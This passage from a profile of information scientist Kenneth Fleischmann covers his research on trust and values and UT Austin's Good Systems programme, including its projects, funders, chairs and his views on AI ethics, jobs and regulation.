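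Donaldson and Conway had objected to the definition on theoretical grounds too. They thought that "accuracy" treated four different ideas as one, and that the model used only a few of the many criteria in research on information quality. Archivists would also find that it left out authenticity, which is whether a document is what it appears to be. A forged birth certificate could give the right date and stay online, unaltered, for years. It would do well on accuracy and stability, but a genealogist should still not rely on it.

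However, the test was narrow, because experienced users of a government archive have already decided that it is worth using, and old records raise different doubts from a page of medical advice. The study is good evidence that the four parts need revising for archives, but it did not test the rest of the model, including the roles of disposition, relevance and recommendation.

Fleischmann returned to the subject during the pandemic. For *Trust in COVID-19 Public Health Information* (2022), Nitin Verma, Fleischmann and colleagues surveyed 454 American adults about their values as well as the sources they trusted, how much attention they paid to the quality of information, and what they knew about the disease. People who paid more attention to quality felt better able to cope with COVID-19. So did people who trusted their personal contacts more, though this association was weaker. People who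 put more weight on the welfare of others tended to pay more attention to quality and, through that, to know more about the disease. All the answers came from a single survey, so the direction of these effects is uncertain. For example, feeling able to cope might make people more willing to check what they read.

### The 2013 book

Fleischmann's book *Information and Human Values* brings together the work of three groups that had mostly ignored each other: social psychologists who study values, librarians who write about the core values of their profession, and researchers in value-sensitive design. Psychologists know how to measure values but seldom study software, and software designers may have no tested way to find out what their users value. Librarians have long debated what a profession should do when its values conflict, for example when protecting a reader's privacy makes it harder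 to offer a personal service.

The book's three cases come from his own research. Two are the educational simulations and computational models he had studied in the field, and the third is communication through and about information technology, which includes the net neutrality work. The book ends with a cycle for studying how values and design affect each other. This mutual influence makes it harder to build software around users' values, because some of those values may have come from software they already use, as when a class took it for granted that a computer is for one person. A designer who surveys such users and builds what they ask for may only be repeating an earlier designer's choice.

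## Good Systems and his public views on AI

Good Systems let Fleischmann apply these ideas on a much larger scale. The programme has 147 active researchers in 28 UT Austin departments, according to UT Austin's *Good Systems*. In *Designing AI Technologies that Benefit Society*, Fleischmann (2019) defined "good systems" as partnerships between people and AI that address society's needs and values. By this definition, software that sorts job applications quickly but rejects people unfairly is not a good system.

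### From small grants to six core projects

UT Austin began planning its "grand challenges" in 2016 by asking its researchers for ideas, which working groups combined into research plans. Three of these plans became grand challenges: one on making Texas resilient, one on community health, and Good Systems. According to slides by UT Austin (2021), the university's own contribution is $10 million for each challenge over eight to ten years.

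Good Systems opened in September 2019 with ten one-year projects, each with a $100,000 grant, The Daily Texan reported at the time. Fleischmann (2020), in *Good Systems Enters Second Year*, counted 21 projects over two years, so some of the research began before the public launch. One project mapped the risk of certain diseases by neighbourhood, and another examined how sensitive Siri and Alexa are to racial and cultural differences.

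Fleischmann told The Daily Texan in October 2019 that the first four years of Good Systems were for defining and developing good systems, and that the years from 2023 to 2027 would be for getting them into use in the technology industry and government.

In 2021 the programme moved most of its effort into six core projects, each planned to last six years, as Jiao (2021) announced in *Passing The Torch; Good Systems Rolls Out Core Research Projects*. Fleischmann leads the project on smart hand tools, and the other five cover public cameras, disinformation, robots, smart cities and racial equity.

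Good Systems' 2025 annual report shows the range of its work. The robot team measured people's stress as they met four-legged robots indoors, and found that stress rose especially when there were several robots or the robots were moving. The camera team designed a way to limit who can see surveillance footage and for what purpose. Min Kyung Lee, Fleischmann's colleague at the iSchool, and her co-authors interviewed 36 employees of an American city government about using technology to treat residents more fairly. The employees often lacked the tools, data and support to do so.

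One product has clearly left the university. The computer scientist Greg Durrett and his colleagues built MiniCheck, which checks whether source documents support a language model's statements, and the company Bespoke Labs now sells a version of it. Much of the other work was still at the prototype stage six years after the launch. For example, one team was building a chatbot to help Austin residents, particularly those whose first language is neither English nor Spanish, prepare for emergencies. UT Austin's *From Research to Results* (2025) reported that the team expected to finish it by the end of that year, but the city had not yet approved it for use.

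The City of Austin has been the programme's main outside partner from the start. By August 2020 it was working with the university on seven projects, including one on ambulance response during extreme events and another on helping homeless people. Fleischmann told UT Austin in August 2026 that most of the core projects still involved the city, and that the programme had deliberately started locally. Starting locally lets researchers work with the officials who will have to run a system. But Austin is a national centre of the AI industry, and a tool that suits its city government may not suit a small town with no technical staff.

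### Who pays

Good Systems had brought in more than $21 million from outside the university by 2025, about twice the university's own planned contribution. The largest single-partner gift that Fleischmann has discussed publicly is $1 million from MITRE. Rose (2022) reported in *New Partnership Will Scale Up Investment in Ethical AI Research and Innovation* that the money would add staff and students to the core projects. The university's defence research office coordinated the gift.

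Companies have paid for some of the research too. Microsoft supported a project on AI for people who are blind or have low vision, Cisco one on the ethics, law and policy of AI, and the Micron Foundation one on disinformation. In the 2025 financial year, however, companies supplied only a small share of the new money:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $1,374,200 | Making AI safer at simplifying medical documents |
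| Open Philanthropy | $885,000 | Research on AI alignment |
| ExxonMobil | $110,000 | Specialised language models |
| Microsoft Research | $80,000 | Fleischmann's project on teaching AI ethics |
| Knight Foundation | $68,000 | Sharing sensitive data |
| City of Austin | $60,000 | Rules and training for city staff who use AI |
| Effective Altruism | $50,000 | Technical AI research |

ExxonMobil and Microsoft together gave about 7 per cent of the $2.6 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, gave more than four times as much as the two companies combined. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act on the goals and values people intend them to have.

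### The chairs and the final year

The chair of Good Systems changes every year, and Fleischmann is the only person to have held the post twice. The handover letters by Strover and Greenberg (2023) and Greenberg and Sentis (2024), both titled *Changing of the Good Systems Chairs*, date the terms in the middle of this list:

| Academic year | Chair | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Kenneth Fleischmann | Information |
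| 2020–21 | Junfeng Jiao | Urban planning |
| 2021–22 | Samuel Baker | English |
| 2022–23 | Sharon Strover | Journalism and media |
| 2023–24 | Sherri Greenberg | Public affairs |
| 2024–25 | Luis Sentis | Aerospace engineering |
| 2025–26 | Kenneth Fleischmann | Information |
| 2026–27 | Chandra Bhat | Transport engineering |

*Changing of the Chairs* (Fleischmann and Bhat, 2026) marked the latest handover on 1 September 2026. Fleischmann stays on the executive team. He reported that his second year included a symposium with 655 attendees and an online conference for several hundred researchers from other universities. He also said that an alliance Good Systems had founded now included 30 researchers from 11 institutions.

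These numbers measure activity, and some are hard to compare with earlier years. The programme's own symposium in 2025 drew just over 180 people, but the programme ran the 2026 event jointly with the university's machine learning and robotics groups, which have their own audiences. In his letter, Fleischmann thanked the programme's external reviewers but did not report their conclusions.

The programme also awarded six small grants from a new round of 48 proposals, each worth up to $50,000 over one year (Wolman, 2026, *Good Systems Awards Seed Grants to Six Faculty Teams Advancing Human-Centered AI*). One team will design a system to help blind people use self-driving vehicles. Another will adapt a flood assessment tool so that tribal nations can apply their own measures of whether a flood defence works. The university expects the teams to find outside money afterwards, which matters more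 than usual because Good Systems is due to end in 2027. Fleischmann has mentioned a "Good Systems 2.0" but has not said what form it would take.

Fleischmann is the founding editor of the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing*, which has no such end date. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists, publishes the journal. It covers research that connects computing with ethics, law, public policy and social responsibility. People who study the effects of software can therefore publish in a computing journal, where the people who write it are more likely to see their work.

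### What AI should do

Fleischmann set out the reasoning behind Good Systems in his 2019 essay. He defines an AI system as one that learns from data to find the best solution to a problem, where "best" usually means most accurate, precise or efficient. None of these qualities guarantees that the result is good for people. He compares a system that has them but isn't good for people to an operation that succeeds although the patient dies. He therefore argues that developers should consider what AI can do and what it should do at the same time.

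Fleischmann borrows the term "technological somnambulism" from the political theorist Langdon Winner to describe how developers sleepwalk through their work, following routines they have learned and see everyone else following. He does not think most harm comes from bad intentions, so he does not expect an ethics course to turn bad students into good ones. He wants students to notice that a design decision is also an ethical one.

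This explanation fits an app that records its users' location only because nobody changed the default. It fits less well when a company collects data deliberately, as do the logistics firms that track workers' bathroom breaks. Better-taught programmers might object to such tracking, but a law or a union contract would probably protect the workers more.

In the essay, he also names conflicts between values, including the three that he and Wallace had found among modellers, but he gives no rule for settling them. He writes that people want both privacy and security but differ in how much of one they would give up for the other.

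Fleischmann argues that AI should be regulated early, because waiting to see what happens would be like shutting the barn door after the horse has gone. He made the same point to The Daily Texan in 2019, calling AI "a life and death matter" and noting that a developer needs only Apple's approval to release a new app in its store.

Acting early is difficult because, although a new technology is easy to change, its effects are hard to foresee. By the time they are clear, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Fleischmann's later remarks on jobs show how hard it is to foresee such effects. He told UT Austin in August 2026 that when Good Systems began, he had thought manual jobs were the most at risk. He had not expected generative AI, which produces text, images and code, to threaten office and professional work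 as much as it has, so a policy based on his expectations in 2019 would have protected the wrong workers first.

### Good for whom

In August 2022 Fleischmann discussed the MITRE partnership on the radio programme Texas Standard. Asked what questions would drive the research, he said that a system can be good for particular people in particular circumstances, but not in absolute terms. The interview appears in KERA News' *New Texas partnership aims to define ethics in artificial intelligence*.

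He gave two examples of AI that people may not know is affecting them. A large shop's software may reject a job application before a person reads it. A delivery company's software may rate a driver as inefficient because it does not account for practical obstacles, such as an apartment complex whose office has not opened yet, and the driver may lose the job.

The driver's problem is missing information, which the company could in principle add. But Fleischmann also warned that AI learns from historical data produced by a racist and sexist society. Suppose an employer trains a program on its past hiring decisions, and its managers used to turn down qualified women. The program could predict those decisions perfectly and still be unfair, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the bias.

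He suggested that governments use their power as customers by declining to buy systems that fall short. He pointed out that some had stopped using facial recognition because of its biases and some of its uses. A city can refuse to buy a system without waiting for a new law, but this approach covers only what governments buy, which leaves out the software in both of his examples.

He made a similar argument about AI and inequality in the student newspaper article *$1 million investment allows for ethical AI research at UT*. He told Lillibridge that AI could make society more just if people designed it properly, but that neglect or malice could create new injustices or make old ones worse.

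### Teaching developers and the public

Microsoft provided $80,000 for Fleischmann's project on AI ethics education, which was part of the first cohort of the company's AI Economy Institute. According to Microsoft, he started from a required ethics course in UT Austin's online master's degree in AI. He planned to survey and interview its students about the course's effects, then work towards a national standard for teaching AI ethics. Students can report changes in their thinking, but a researcher would have to look at their later work to find out whether the course affected what they build.

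The cohort's research appeared in Lavista Ferres (2026), *Degrees of Change*, a book on AI and higher education. Chapter 6, "The Mutual Alignment of AI and Society", closely matches Fleischmann's subject and calls in its subtitle for "complementary literacies in ethics and AI". According to the chapter, AI developers need to learn about society and get beyond the idea that AI is "just a tool". Policymakers and the public need to learn about AI to overcome "information asymmetry", where one side knows much more than the other.

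Fleischmann had objected to the "just a tool" view in 2019, when he quoted the historian Melvin Kranzberg's law that technology is neither good nor bad, "nor is it neutral". The essay is mainly about developers, but the chapter's second half is about a different group. An official who does not understand how a hiring program works can hardly write rules for it, even if its makers know a lot about ethics.

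Microsoft has its own interest in this research. Microsoft's *AIEI's Inaugural cohort* describes the institute as a corporate think tank and says the findings should feed back into the company's initiatives, including its training programmes. The book's lead author, Juan Lavista Ferres, is Microsoft's chief data scientist and describes the book as the first in a Microsoft series.

### Jobs, risk and regulation in 2026

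In April 2026 Fleischmann told the Austin television station KXAN that "we have to be able to look several steps ahead" because AI was advancing so quickly. He also wanted Texas and the United States to stay competitive in AI, but "in a responsible manner", according to UT Austin's *Ken Fleischmann Featured in KXAN Story on Austin's AI Debate* (2026). He had expressed similar aims in 2022, when he welcomed MITRE's gift and said that AI should serve economic competitiveness and national security as well as justice. These aims can conflict when acting responsibly would mean releasing a product later than rivals do, and his remarks to KXAN do not say what a company should do in that case.

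He was more specific in the August interview with UT Austin, saying that skilled trade workers now have "pretty good job security relative to us knowledge workers". He gave no employment figures to support this impression. The union apprentices in his own research also did not expect AI to replace them, though they are not neutral judges of their own prospects. He also pointed out that people can now use AI coding tools to create software without technical training, so tradespeople could design new features for their smart tools themselves.

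Asked about the future of AI ethics, Fleischmann said he was "cautiously optimistic" that AI would generally be a force for good, even though the stakes had become far greater. He was most confident that Good Systems had chosen the right problem. He had seen companies create AI ethics boards and new jobs such as "AI governance analyst", but he had also seen many of them disband their boards. He thought the attention to generative AI could distract people from less visible systems, such as the software that directs delivery workers from stop to stop, who often don't know how it decides.

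Fleischmann has said less about catastrophic risk. His 2019 essay opens with a list of contrasting statements about AI, including that it "could end civilization as we know it", but he does not develop the point. A later heading reads "It's Not (Just) Killer Robots", and he goes on to discuss more familiar dangers, such as privacy breaches, unemployment and undermined elections. When the 2026 interviewer asked how his ideas about what could go wrong had changed, he talked about jobs. He does not discuss in either the essay or the interview whether people could lose control of AI or whether companies should pause its development.

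Some of Fleischmann's colleagues work closer to those questions. Brad Knox, a computer scientist, leads a Good Systems theme called "Alignment and Safety", and Open Philanthropy's grant supports Knox's research with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Good Systems also joined the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2024, Fleischmann took part in a public discussion on trust and transparency that Good Systems co-hosted as part of its work with the consortium.

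On regulation, he told UT Austin that AI had remained "relatively bipartisan" while many other issues had become polarised. He based this on panels he had sat on with elected Republicans and Democrats, where he found much common ground. But politicians who accept an invitation to discuss responsible AI at a university are probably more open to regulation than their parties are. It is also easier to agree that AI needs responsible rules than to agree on what they should be.

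The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives his claim some support, since a Republican governor signed it in 2025. Among other things, the act forbids people to develop or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. Fleischmann said that several members of Good Systems had testified at hearings on it. He did not name them or say what they had asked for, so it is difficult to tell whether they influenced the law. He also recalled that a European Parliament delegation had called the programme's goals and work "very European", which he said his team took as the highest compliment.

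A month after the interview, the Texas Republican congressman Jodey Arrington argued at the Texas Tribune Festival that the country should be careful not to over-regulate AI companies, because it had too much at stake in the race with China. Sherri Greenberg, Fleischmann's co-author and a former chair of Good Systems, was on the same panel and disagreed with him about how far regulation should go, UT Austin reported. One panel is not enough evidence that the parties are divided on the issue.
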